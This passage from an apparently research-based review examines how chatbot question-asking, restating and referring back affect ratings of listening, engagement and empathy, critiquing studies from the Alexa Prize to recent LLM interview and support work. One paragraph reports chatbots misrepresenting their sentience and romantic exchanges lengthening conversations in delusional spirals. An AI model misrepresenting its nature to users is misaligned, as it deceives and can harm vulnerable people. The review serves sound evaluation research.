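That is plausible, since the two ratings measure different things. Someone can find a chat pleasant overall even if one sentence that no person would write convinces them they are talking to a machine. Asking more questions doesn't remove such sentences. Humanness was lowest at the highest question rate, although that difference is also small enough to be chance.

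The chatbot's match with humans in engagingness is less impressive than it looks. In the unadjusted scores, the human partners led by 0.24 points. Two strangers playing invented characters for six turns may also not enjoy the conversation much, which would make the human score easier to match.

### More related replies did not raise listening scores

If listening scores reflected how well the chatbot used what people said, they should have risen when its replies related more closely to the user's messages. See and colleagues tested this by making the chatbot favor words similar in meaning to those in the user's last message. When a user asked, "Do you go get coffee often", the chatbot originally replied, "I do, when I am not playing the piano." With a moderate weighting toward related words, it replied, "I do, usually at starbucks", which is better. With a stronger weighting, it replied,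 "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc."

The chatbot scored highest on listening, at 3.37, without any push toward or away from related words. As the researchers pushed it harder toward related words, the score fell to 3.27, 3.03 and then 2.69. Crowdworkers still gave some weight to relatedness. When the researchers pushed the chatbot away from related words, its listening score fell to 2.84, though its replies also made less sense.

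The researchers' measurements suggest that they pushed the chatbot too hard toward using related words. This is a simpler explanation than the one they suspected, that slightly nonsensical replies were to blame. They calculated how similar each reply was to the message before it, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. Human-written replies averaged 0.17, and the chatbot without a push averaged 0.14. The gentlest push that crowdworkers tested raised the chatbot's average to 0.44, far above the human level. People who are listening often answer briefly and add something new, rather than filling their replies with words related to the last message. The experiment therefore showed that crowdworkers don't reward replies filled with related words, but it was a poor test of whether they would reward more attentive ones.

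Conditional training worked well for questions but failed for relatedness. The network could learn a simple feature of its own replies, such as a question mark, but it barely learned how a reply should relate to the user's message. In 2019, it was much easier to make a chatbot ask more questions than to make it respond better to what people said.

### Personal questions for live users

Users of the Alexa Prize chatbots had no instructions to get acquainted and could leave whenever they liked, so their conversations were less artificial than those in the crowdworker experiments. In *Let's Get Personal*, Bowden and Walker (2023) tested two kinds of playful question in Athena, the entry from the University of California, Santa Cruz. Some questions offered a choice, such as whether the user would rather own a lion or a gorilla, and others posed an open hypothetical, such as which board game the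 user would choose to be the best in the world at.

Each kind of question had its own trial, in which Athena could ask it in about three quarters of conversations. The trials counted only conversations longer than six exchanges, to leave out people who had hung up early or by accident. Neither kind made a detectable difference to ratings. Conversations in which Athena could ask either-or questions averaged 3.71 stars out of 5, and the others averaged 3.78 (p = .71). For hypothetical questions, the averages were 3.70 and 3.72 (p = .73).

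Despite this, the paper's subtitle is "Personal Questions Improve SocialBot Performance in the Alexa Prize". Bowden and Walker base this claim on a different comparison. Conversations in which Athena had asked at least two either-or questions averaged 4.27 stars, and those with at least three averaged 4.38. Both averages were higher than the same 3.78 for all the conversations without such questions, and both differences were statistically significant.

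This comparison is unfair because it selects for long conversations. Athena asked at most one either-or question per topic, so a user had to stay for several topics to hear three. The conversations with at least three lasted 72 exchanges on average, compared with 22 for the unselected group. People who stay for 72 exchanges are mostly enjoying themselves already, and they would probably have given high ratings without the questions. A fair comparison would use either users who stayed equally long without the questions or everyone in both groups. The comparison that included everyone found no gain.

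The trials leave open whether personal questions are useful. Athena opened its conversations by asking people about their names, hobbies and vacation plans, so users in both groups already heard plenty of questions, and adding another kind may have made little difference. When Athena asked users how it could be more interesting, some requested more personal questions and others wanted it to say more about itself.

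### Questions, statements or both

The Stanford team's Alexa Prize chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, relied heavily on questions to keep conversations going. One part of it asked people to name something they would like to talk about, such as a place they would love to visit. In *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020) found that repeated requests of this kind led to "decision fatigue" and that many users couldn't think of anything, though they don't report how many.

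The team also tried having the chatbot only make a statement, such as that Mexico was one of its favorite places, and having it make the statement before asking the question. Users named something new in 26.4% of turns after a question alone, 27.2% after a statement alone and 32.8% after both. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the statement gives people an example and briefly takes the attention off them. The experiment measured whether users supplied a topic, not whether they liked the conversation better.

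*An Approach to Inference-Driven Dialogue Management within a Social Chatbot* (2021), by another team in the contest, similarly reports that users were more engaged when the chatbot mixed questions with remarks they could respond to as they wished, because this broke up an "interrogative" style.

Some of Chirpy Cardinal's questions came from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model wrote 20 possible replies each time, and the chatbot generally picked one with a question so that the user would have something to respond to. But most of these conversations broke down after a few turns, because the model eventually asked a question that made no sense or that the user had already answered. Asking more questions gives a chatbot that can't follow the conversation more chances to make such mistakes.

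### Removing questions

Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021), members of the same team, then ran a test close to the one an evaluator would want. In *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, they removed 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the questions from many of Chirpy Cardinal's replies, leaving only the statements, and collected 157,363 turns from live users. They wanted to increase user initiative, which is how much the user, rather than the chatbot, steers the conversation. For example, a user asked for their favorite animal shows more initiative by adding that they want to get a golden retriever than by only answering "dogs".

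Users wrote slightly more when the chatbot asked fewer questions. Their messages averaged 3.77 words or word pieces when no questions were removed and 4.01 when all the removable ones were. In a separate test on a single turn, users' messages averaged 3.55 after a question, 3.74 after a statement with a question, and 4.36 after a statement alone. Some users also complained that the chatbot asked too many questions.

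But average ratings fell slightly as the questions disappeared. Hardy and colleagues report no figures for this. They consider Alexa Prize ratings noisy, and they suspect that their chatbot wasn't built to handle users who take the lead. Its questions encouraged short, predictable answers, which it could deal with. Without those questions, it had to respond to whatever users brought up, and it probably did so badly.

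If that is right, a question can raise ratings by steering the user toward subjects the chatbot handles well, which has little to do with curiosity or attention. This makes the conversation better if the chatbot would have failed at a more open one, but only narrows it if the chatbot could have handled the open one. The slight fall in ratings also fits the idea that users reward questions as a surface cue, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

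### Why a longer conversation may not be a better one

Amazon wanted the Alexa Prize chatbots to hold long conversations, and Venkatesh and colleagues used the number of turns as a sign of engagement. Bowden and Walker treated longer conversations as confirmation that their questions worked. Length is a useful measure because a computer can record it for every conversation and bored people tend to leave. But a question prompts an answer, so it can add a turn even when the user isn't interested. For example, someone about to say goodbye may answer one last question out of politeness.

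Length also affects the number of questions, because a long conversation leaves room for more of them. In the Athena trials, the number of personal questions in a conversation correlated very strongly with its length (.82 for either-or questions and .80 for hypothetical ones). Yet Athena's conversations were on average only 0.4 exchanges longer when it could ask either-or questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Each of these questions took up two exchanges, one to ask it and one to respond to the answer, and from the published counts, they must have filled at least 1.2 exchanges per conversation on average. The questions therefore seem to have mostly replaced other talk, and the strong correlation arose largely because people who stayed longer heard more of them.

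Chirpy Cardinal's results support the same conclusion. Conversations averaged 21.3 turns with all the questions included and 21.1 with all the removable ones removed, so questions may not always prolong a conversation. To find out whether they do, an evaluator has to compare randomly assigned versions, and should subtract the exchanges that the questions take up before treating any extra length as a sign of interest.

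Even when conversations really do run longer, the reasons can differ. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) compared a basic and an enhanced setup for explaining a topic, in an experiment with 277 participants. People talked to the enhanced one for about 13 minutes instead of 12 and sent 9.3 messages instead of 8.2, which the researchers took as a sign of greater engagement. But the enhanced setup also gave shorter replies, so people may have needed more messages to get the same explanation.

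Among Chirpy Cardinal's users, ratings rose with the number of turns up to a point and then fell. Paranjape and colleagues thought the chatbot might have run out of fresh material. A long conversation can also be a sign of harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat histories of people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, they continued for over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who were already deeply involved may have received more of those messages. But an evaluator who counted turns would have scored these conversations among the most successful.

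### Present-day language models

The chatbots in these rating experiments are all obsolete. The version that did best, with questions in 65.7% of its replies, was a small network that often couldn't stay on the subject. A chatbot with little to say may gain a lot by letting the user talk instead. A current language model can usually say something worth reading, so it may lose more by replacing a remark with a question, but it can also ask much better questions. The 2019 optimum could therefore be too high or too low for a current model, and there is no good reason to adopt it as a target.

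Recent experiments have focused more on which questions a model asks, or whether it asks any, than on the effect of asking at different rates. For example, *Is That Clear?* (2026) compared people who received clarifying questions with people who didn't, and found that the first group took about a quarter less time to judge the answers that followed.

In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) classified the questions in four public collections of conversations with AI assistants. Only 17% to 28% were what they call curiosity-oriented, such as "What assumptions are you making?" Many of the rest asked for details of the task or offered to continue. An assistant's question rate may therefore depend largely on how often it asks for such details or offers to continue. See's team had other kinds of questions in mind when they counted question marks in small talk.

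They also compared users' replies. In one collection, replies were about 11 words longer after a curiosity-oriented question than after another kind of question in a similar context. The researchers did not control what the models asked, so users who were already more interested may have prompted the more curious questions. The researchers separately measured how much curiosity users showed over the next five messages and found no advantage for curiosity-oriented questions in the first three.

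In a more direct test, they showed 50 people requests that other users had written, each with three possible replies. One answered directly, one asked about the task or offered to continue, and one asked a curiosity-oriented question. Across 230 judgments, participants most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural. But they more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking or asking about the topic. As with enjoyment and listening in 2019, the result depended on what the researchers asked people to judge.

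These participants were observers who compared single replies, not whole conversations. They chose between an answer and a question, whereas many assistants now give both in the same message. Their preference for direct answers also varied with the request. They were more open to a question when the user wanted advice on a dilemma or help with creative work, and less open when the user wanted an explanation. In a small pilot, Borah and colleagues found that simply instructing a model to ask more curiosity-oriented questions made it do so, but the questions did not necessarily become more useful.

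## Checking whether a question shows that the chatbot listened

To tell whether a question used anything the user said, someone has to read it alongside the user's messages, because how often a chatbot asks questions doesn't show this. A quick test is whether the question would make just as much sense if the user had written something else. If it would, it is no evidence that the chatbot took in what the user wrote.

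Some follow-up questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", fail this test because they could come after almost any message. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five AI interviewers, one of which asked a more specific question that would make little sense after a different answer. It reminded a participant that they had mentioned an age-based split among Asian Americans, then asked for examples of politicians or policies that older and younger people supported differently.

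Repeating a user's words is easier than using their meaning. *An Analysis of User Behaviors for Objectively Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot for practicing job interviews. To ask a follow-up question, the robot took a keyword from the applicant's answer and asked for more details about it, much as ELIZA copied words into a template. Each of 43 students practiced with two versions, one with follow-ups and one without. Comparing them could have shown whether the follow-ups made students feel better understood, but the paper relates the ratings to how the students spoke and doesn't report the effect of the follow-ups.

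### Acknowledging and restating

A chatbot doesn't have to ask a question to show that it used an answer. It can restate the answer instead, which is one form of grounding, the work speakers do to establish that they understand each other well enough to go on. A listener who only says "That's interesting" claims to understand without showing what they understood. Putting the speaker's point into other words lets the speaker check and correct it.

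Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, studied 15 interviews in which a voice chatbot running on a 2025 OpenAI model asked university students about their use of AI. The researchers sorted the chatbot's 428 turns into seven categories. Bare acknowledgements made up 27.1% of the turns and restatements 7.0%. Only 4.9% were probes that asked for an example or more detail, although the researchers had instructed the chatbot to build on people's answers.

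The students then discussed the experience with a human researcher. Those who praised the chatbot's listening pointed to its restatements, while others found its stock phrases hollow. One said, "It just kept saying, wow, that's interesting." These remarks come from a few people, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether students who heard more restatements felt better heard. They call the link between restatements and feeling heard suggestive. They settled coders' disagreements about the categories by discussion and did not calculate how often the coders had agreed.

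The figure for restatements is probably too low as well. The question categories add up to exactly the 230 turns that contained a question, so a turn that restated an answer and then asked something counted only as a question. The chatbot does this in the excerpt that Zhang and colleagues print, where it mentions the student's points about generating data and simulating training, then asks about drawbacks. Anyone judging a chatbot's questions needs to code the restatement and the question in such a turn separately.

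### The same questions, with and without listening

Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *If I Hear You Correctly*, built two chatbots that asked the same interview questions, such as what people enjoyed doing in their spare time, in the same order. One also had "active listening" skills on four topics. It used text classifiers to match an answer to a common theme, such as coping with change, and replied with a randomly chosen comment suited to that theme. When it couldn't identify a theme, it gave a default response.

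Of the 206 crowdworkers who completed an interview, 108 had the listening version. After each topic, everyone rated from 1 to 5 how well the chatbot understood them. Over the four topics, the listening version scored 13.22 out of 20 and the other version 11.13, a gap of about half a standard deviation. People with the listening version also rated their chat experience higher (3.81 against 3.19 out of 5) and wrote more (126 words against 101). Their answers scored 21.28 out of 32 on an index of relevance, clarity and specificity, against 16.83 for the other group.

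However, the listening version often failed to recognize what people meant. When it asked about people's biggest challenge, its classifiers found on average only 36% of the answers that expressed a given theme. They were trained mostly on interviews with students, and many crowdworkers wrote about money. On hobbies, the classifiers found 85%. If the ratings reflected real understanding, they should have risen more for hobbies than for challenges. Xiao and colleagues report only the total for the four topics, so we can't tell whether they did.

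We also can't tell which comments helped. The chatbot could paraphrase, summarize, name the user's emotions or encourage them to continue, and the researchers didn't test these separately. Their example of encouragement is "You've made an interesting point, could you elaborate?", a question that could follow nearly anything. The listening version may therefore have asked more questions than the other version, even though both had the same planned interview questions.

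*Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) tested an even larger combination of features. About 600 video game players answered a survey, half through a chatbot and half through an ordinary web form. The chatbot got better answers, but it differed from the form in its conversational style, its comments and its ability to probe. The researchers deliberately measured the combined effect of these differences.

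### A robot told not to ask

*A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025) came closer to separating listening from asking. The robot asked every participant the same nine prepared questions, starting with whether they would like to be famous. One version only asked these questions. Another also made short reactions, such as "oh wow!" or "oh no...", while the person was speaking. The third made these reactions too, and followed each answer with a response written by the language model GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to paraphrase the answer and to reflect and validate the person's feelings, in about 28 words and without asking any questions.

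The researchers recruited 65 people and analyzed data from 60 of them, with 20 for each version. Afterwards, participants rated the robot on questions adapted from See and colleagues. The table shows average ratings out of 4.

| Rating | Prepared questions only | With short reactions | With short reactions and listening responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the robot paid attention | 2.45 | 2.60 | 3.40 |
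| How much it tried to get to know them | 3.10 | 2.85 | 3.30 |
| How much they enjoyed talking to it | 3.05 | 3.30 | 3.35 |

Short reactions alone made no reliable difference to the attention rating, but adding the listening responses raised it by 0.8 points (p = .003). With so few people, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2 points. Even a gain of 0.4 is larger than the 0.25-point difference in listening ratings between the best and worst question rates in the experiment by See and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the machines were very different, but it suggests that what a chatbot says about an answer can matter more to how attentive it seems than how often it asks questions.

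The experiment shows that a robot can seem more attentive without more prepared questions. The benefit did not clearly extend to enjoyment, perceived empathy or closeness, although the study was too small to reliably detect modest gains. The robot asked questions in all three versions, so the experiment doesn't show how people would rate a robot that asked none.

One participant who heard the listening responses said that the robot "was asking insightful questions", but everyone had heard the same prepared questions. Perhaps the responses made those questions seem more thoughtful, or GPT-4o sometimes asked a question of its own despite the instruction. Tran and colleagues don't report checking whether it did, though their conclusion credits the robot's "follow-up questions". Chatbots don't always follow instructions about asking questions. The one that Zhang and colleagues studied asked two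 or more questions in 28.7% of its question turns after they had told it to ask one at a time.

If the responses did improve how the questions came across, users' ratings of a chatbot's questions won't measure the questions alone. Users may give a question credit for the comment before it.

### Referring back to last week

A chatbot can also show that it kept a user's answer by mentioning it later. In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023), 169 people talked to a chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing. One version quoted what the user had said the week before, another paraphrased it, and a third mentioned only the general subject. All three reacted to the user's latest message in the same way.

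In the last week, people rated the version that quoted them and the version that paraphrased them as more engaged in the discussion than the third version. They also agreed less that these two versions were not paying attention. Three of these four differences are fairly secure. The fourth, the engagement rating of the version that quoted people (p = .04), would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing three versions.

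A chatbot only has to store a user's text to quote it. The paraphrases weren't much more sophisticated, because the researchers had written them in advance for common kinds of answer and a program picked one. Users were right that these versions of the chatbot stored their answers, but that doesn't show that the chatbot understood them.

Cox and colleagues also interviewed participants and described all three versions to them. All 15 interviewees ranked the version without specific references last. Ten preferred paraphrases and five preferred quotations. One participant who had used the version without specific references complained that the chatbot referred to its own question and added, "He didn't make reference to my answer."

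The higher ratings didn't come with any measurable change in behavior. People who heard specific references weren't more interested in continuing to use the chatbot, and they didn't give longer answers. The quoting version also made people more concerned that it was collecting too much personal information.

### What caused the gain in attentiveness

The robot and flossing experiments show that perceived attentiveness can rise without any change to the planned questions. The interview chatbot result points the same way but is less clear, because one of the listening techniques could itself be a question. So if a new version of a chatbot asks more follow-up questions and users find it more attentive, the questions may not be the reason. Language models often restate the user's point before asking a specific question, so the evaluator should count restatements in both versions before crediting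 the questions.

It is harder to say whether the content of a response matters. None of these experiments tested an equally long response that ignored the person's answer, such as "Thank you for being so open. It isn't always easy to talk about yourself." The robot might therefore have gained from saying anything at all before its next question. The flossing study is better evidence that content matters, because even the version without specific references acknowledged the earlier conversation. But none of these researchers compared restatements alone with follow-up questions alone, so we don't know which does more to make people feel listened to. The ratings also don't show that the chatbot understood. They wouldn't show that about a person either, because people can successfully feign listening.

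### What users notice

Users notice when a chatbot asks for something they have already told it. One participant in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues introduced himself as a student who liked to watch football in his spare time. He was annoyed when the chatbot later asked about his hobbies. The chatbot treated each topic separately, so commenting on his latest answer could not have prevented the mistake.

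Ivey and colleagues found the same problem in newer systems. They ran 15 studies in which five AI interviewers, all using the language model GPT-5.4 mini, interviewed 450 people. For each interviewer, they read the eight transcripts with the lowest ratings for overall experience, and the most common failure was repetitive questioning. "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question," one person said. Some interviewers repeated a question when the answer seemed insufficient, even if the person had nothing to add. Because this analysis covered only the lowest-rated interviews, we don't know how often people gave a good rating despite repetition.

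In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 65% of 66 respondents said the AI kept the interview on topic, but some complained in their comments that its questions were generic or repetitive and that it adapted little to their circumstances. The 66 did not include people who had abandoned the interview, who may have had worse complaints.

A repeated question is easy to catch because the user remembers answering it. None of these studies tested whether users notice when a new question could have followed any answer. Tailored questions also aren't always more productive. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes conflicting results on follow-ups written by language models. In one comparison, GPT-4's follow-ups drew out less detailed feedback than a fixed list written by people, but two other studies suggested that model-written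 follow-ups can deepen answers.

### Coding a conversation

Users may not notice that a question is generic, so an evaluator also has to read transcripts. A coder can check three things about each question the chatbot asks.

1. Does the question depend on the user's last message? Replace that message with a different one on the same subject. If the question still fits, the answer is no. If the question depends on an earlier message, note which one.
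2. Has the user already answered it anywhere in the conversation?
3. Does the chatbot's next reply use the answer? Something in the reply should have been different if the user had answered differently. "Thanks for sharing!" doesn't count, and neither does a restatement that gets the answer wrong.

Researchers have used similar codes for conversations between people. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) has one code for a doctor who begins by repeating or rewording what the patient just said, and another for whether the turn after an answer uses that answer. In *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed an automatic measure of how far teachers build on what students say. Higher scores correlated with better instruction in three collections of educational data.

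Suppose a user writes that they have just started learning the cello and can practice only after ten at night, when their children are asleep. The chatbot asks, "What made you choose the cello?" The user explains that an aunt gave them hers, which had been in a cupboard for 20 years. The chatbot replies, "Great choice! When do you usually practice?" The user repeats that it's after ten and adds that the neighbors have started to complain. The chatbot suggests a rubber mute to make the cello quieter, then asks whether the user has replaced the strings since taking it out of the cupboard. They haven't, and the chatbot advises doing that first because strings that old may snap.

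| Question | Depends on the last message? | Already answered? | Next reply uses the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What made you choose the cello? | Yes | No | No |
| When do you usually practice? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have you replaced the strings? | No, on an earlier one | No | Yes |

The first question looks the best on its own, but the chatbot didn't use the answer until two replies later, when it mentioned the cupboard. A coder should note such delayed use, because a chatbot that saves a detail for when it matters has used it well. The chatbot should not have asked the second question, but the answer brought up the neighbors and led to useful advice. Adding the codes into a single score would hide these differences.

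Failing the first check isn't always a fault, since people change the subject for good reasons and an interviewer has topics to cover. Passing the first two checks doesn't show much, because even ELIZA's tactless question about the grandfather's death would pass them. The third check is harder to pass with a template. To suggest a mute, the chatbot had to connect the neighbors' complaint with the noise of the cello, and Weizenbaum took that kind of inference as the test of understanding.

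Two people should independently code some of the same conversations, because these judgments are not clear-cut. Ivey and colleagues had three people with experience in qualitative research make related judgments, such as how well an interviewer adapted its questions to the answers. They agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .62 to .70 (alpha is another measure of agreement with a maximum of 1). A language model agreed with the median human rating about as well, at .60 to .80, so a model could code a large collection after the evaluator has checked it against people on a sample. But those raters saw only ten-turn excerpts, and a coder needs the whole conversation to catch a chatbot asking for something the user mentioned half an hour earlier.

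## Judging questions in emotional conversations

A question can follow from what the user said, ask for something new and lead to a better reply, but still be the wrong thing to say to someone who is upset. If a user writes that their girlfriend cheated on them and the chatbot asks how they found out, the user may not want to relive that moment just to answer it. Similarly, a mourner would not want ELIZA to ask whether their grandfather's death is important to them. So a rater also has to consider emotional appropriateness, meaning whether a reply suits what the user is feeling.

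### What a question asks and what it is for

The exchange about the girlfriend comes from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,850 short text conversations between crowdworkers. In each conversation, one person described an emotional experience and the other was told to respond with empathy. The listeners asked at least one question in 61% of the conversations. *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Questions in Social Dialogs* (Svikhnushina, Voinea and colleagues, 2022) gives each question two labels, an act and an intent. The act is what the listener asks for, such as new facts or the cause of an event. The intent is the emotional effect the question is meant to have on the other person.

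There are nine acts and twelve intents. Three crowdworkers labeled each question in a large sample, and the researchers kept labels that at least two of them chose. By these labels, 52.5% of the questions requested new facts, 19.2% asked about consequences, 10.5% asked about causes and 5.7% suggested a solution. The table shows half of the intents.

| Intent | Share of questions | What the speaker said | What the listener asked |
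|---|---|---|---|
| Express interest | 55.2% | They applied for a better-paid job | "what is the position?" |
| Express concern | 20.3% | They cry when they think of their sister | "what happened to her!?" |
| Sympathize | 7.3% | Their girlfriend cheated on them | "How did you find out?" |
| Offer relief | 3.2% | Their favorite bakery stopped making donuts | "Can you get donuts somewhere else?" |
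| De-escalate | 1.6% | A neighbor won't clean up trash | "Have you tried to talk to them about it?" |
| Moralize | 0.6% | They broke a remote control and blamed their child | "Did you apologize to him?" |

A question rate would count all six alike, though the last is a reproach and the one about the neighbor is mostly advice. The act alone doesn't determine what a question expresses, either. "What happened!?" expresses interest after good news and concern after bad, though it asks for the same thing both times.

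The crowdworkers often disagreed about both labels, and slightly more about intent. Fleiss' kappa was .34 for acts and .27 for intents, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An intent label also records what a reader thinks the question was for, which may differ from how it felt to the person asked. "How did you find out?" counts as sympathy in the taxonomy, but someone who had just been betrayed could easily take it as prying.

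Svikhnushina and colleagues found that when the listener's first reply contained a question, almost half of the speakers who had started out negative no longer sounded negative in their next message. The researchers took this as a sign that the questions worked. But they did not compare these conversations with ones in which the listener asked nothing, and people may sound calmer because they are answering a factual question. One speaker complains that their cat vomited on their shoes, is asked "Is your cat ill?" and answers that it just ate too much. The labels record a change from negative to neutral, but nothing in the answer shows that the speaker feels better.

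### When a question helps

A question helps most when the chatbot doesn't yet know why the person is upset. Someone who cries when they think of their sister may be grieving, estranged from her, or worried about an illness. A chatbot that offers condolences without asking is guessing that the sister has died, and it may be wrong.

People also complain when a chatbot skips this step. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a large technology company talked to one of four chatbots, built on older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, about whatever they needed help with. After each conversation, they rated every reply themselves. One participant described a conflict with a close friend, received a list of five possible solutions, and commented that the chatbot "didn't show much interest in understanding my issue beyond my initial input". Another, who was having trouble with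 their boss, objected to "jumping to solutions right away". A third told the chatbot that its seven suggestions were overwhelming, and it apologized but sent three more.

These comments are only illustrations, since writing them was optional and the researchers chose which to print. The ratings are consistent with the comments. One chatbot ran on GPT-4 with extra instructions to be empathic, which included asking reflective questions. Participants rated the other three chatbots 0.35 to 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks. The instructions covered much besides questions, so we can't tell how much the questions contributed to the higher ratings.

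A question can also get in the way of comfort. In an experiment by Knob, Rigatti and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Listening to Me?*, ChatGPT and Gemini continued conversations that a communication expert had begun. One speaker is fed up with someone who leaves the sink full of dirty dishes and says at the outset that they have already asked him to wash up. After some sympathetic replies, Gemini's listener asks whether the speaker has "considered talking to him directly". They have, of course. This question is really advice, and it makes the speaker explain again why the obvious remedy failed. (Gemini wrote both sides of this part of the conversation, so it doesn't show how a real person would have reacted.)

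If the user has already said what happened and how they feel, asking for more detail delays the response they were hoping for. They also may not want to share that detail. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), an evaluation of emotional support chatbots with difficult users, uses separate scales for whether the user's mood improves and whether the chatbot respects the user's boundaries. Separate scales make sense because a user may leave in a better mood even after a chatbot has pressed them to reveal something they would rather have kept private.

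### A popular template without questions

Chatbots can earn high ratings for empathy while asking almost no questions. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Three language models wrote 303 replies, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290.

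Three coders marked the phrases in each reply that used any of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, giving advice, asking questions, and validation (telling someone that their feelings are understandable). The coders agreed fairly well on a sample of 100 replies (Krippendorff's alpha of .78), and one of them coded the rest. They identified questions by their purpose rather than their punctuation, so "I wonder if..." could count as one. They split "Have you tried talking to someone" into a question and a piece of advice.

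The coders had marked where each tactic occurred, so the researchers could search for common sequences. They found a template that starts with paraphrasing and validation, sometimes after a line such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then alternates advice, information and more paraphrasing with further reassurance. Between 83% and 90% of each model's replies fitted this template, compared with 40% of the human replies. When a model's reply fitted, the template accounted for 85% to 92% of that reply on average.

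The researchers derived the template from these same replies, so it should fit them well. They then tried it on nearly 3,000 replies from newer models to another 1,000 posts, this time using a language model to do the coding. It fitted 60% to 83% of the replies, depending on the model, but only 6% of the top-voted human comments. Part of that gap arises because people wrote about their own lives in 68% of the human comments, a tactic that isn't in the template and that the models in the first study never used.

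The template doesn't include questions either. In the first study, they appeared in 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 10.9% of Llama 3.1's and 0.9% of Qwen2.5's. The paper gives the same two figures for how often Llama and Qwen offered personal help, so one pair may be an error. Questions may have been rare because the models were told to write a single reply of 100 to 150 words, which gave them no chance to use an answer.

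Gueorguieva and colleagues recruited 500 people online to rate the replies. Each person read four to eight posts, each with one reply, and rated the reply's empathy and appropriateness from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. The human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, and the three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The models' lead can't have come from asking more questions, because the human replies contained more questions.

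### Do raters reward the pattern?

If raters give high marks to any reply that paraphrases, validates and advises in the usual order, an empathy rating shows little about whether the reply suited the person. The template study gives reason to suspect this but doesn't confirm it. The models used the template more and got higher ratings, but their replies also differed from the human ones in many other ways. A better test would compare ratings of the 40% of human replies that fitted the template with ratings of the 60% that didn't, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

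If raters do reward the pattern, they may be right to. Expressing sympathy, acknowledging that the situation sounds hard and then offering an idea is a reasonable order in which to help someone. People have said "I'm so sorry for your loss" at funerals for generations, and mourners don't seem to mind that it isn't original. Gueorguieva and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned effective behaviors. They also point out that a reply can follow the template without being a canned message, because the paraphrase has to fit what the person wrote.

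This defense works best for a single reply, which is all the 500 raters saw. Zhan (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, reports that in longer conversations models tend to repeat their empathic moves from one turn to the next. Training two small models to score well on empathy while varying their moves raised their empathy scores by an average of 25.3% and cut repetition by 26.3% in the larger one. This combined training also beat training for empathy alone, so the variety seems to have helped.

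A template can also fail to adjust to how upset someone is. In the simulated conversations in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026), models gave advice in 58.9% of their turns, about as often to users in high distress as to calmer ones. Validation rose with distress, from 28.4% to 59.4% of turns, but the label for validation was unreliable and one model did not show the increase.

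Ratings of whole conversations can depend heavily on a single bad reply. In the study by Suh and colleagues, participants rated a conversation about 0.66 points lower for empathy, out of 5, if they had marked at least one reply in it as poor. This estimate adjusts for the chatbot, the topic and the participant's mood beforehand. Some participants may have marked a reply as poor because the whole conversation had annoyed them, so the reply may not have caused all of the drop. Still, a rater who sees only one good question could miss an unwelcome list of tips right after it.

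The participants also rated each reply for interest, meaning curiosity and attention, separately from six other aspects of empathy. The seven ratings moved together so closely (Cronbach's alpha of .96) that the interest score mostly reflects whether the participant liked the reply, which makes it a poor measure of the effect of a question.

### Experts, crowdworkers and language models

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested how well crowdworkers and language models agree with experts when rating conversations. They took 50 conversations from each of four collections: EmpatheticDialogues, replies to Reddit posts about mental health, written replies to people's recorded stories, and practice conversations about trouble at work. The experts were three of the paper's authors, who have expertise in communication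 and rated the conversations on 21 items.

The table shows agreement on five of the items, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The figures for agreement between experts are medians of the three pairs, and the model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Rating item | Experts with each other | Experts and model | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to explore the person's experiences and feelings | .76 | .76 | .51 |
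| Asks questions and encourages elaboration | .69 | .86 | .43 |
| Communicates an understanding of experiences and feelings | .29 | .59 | .37 |
| Paraphrases to demonstrate understanding | .43 | .59 | .14 |
| Would make the person feel cared for | .55 | .60 | .14 |

Experts agreed much more on whether someone had asked or explored than on whether they had shown understanding. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the clear signs of questions in the text. Questions are therefore easy to score consistently, but the items on asking and exploring don't measure whether the question was welcome. Raters could agree almost perfectly that "How did you find out?" encourages elaboration without considering whether the user wanted to elaborate.

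Across all 21 items, the median agreement was .58 among experts, .60 between experts and Gemini, and .33 between experts and crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as .20, but its item-by-item results give .33.) Gemini's instructions included the researchers' account of empathic communication and, for each collection, three examples with expert scores, while the crowdworkers had little or no training.

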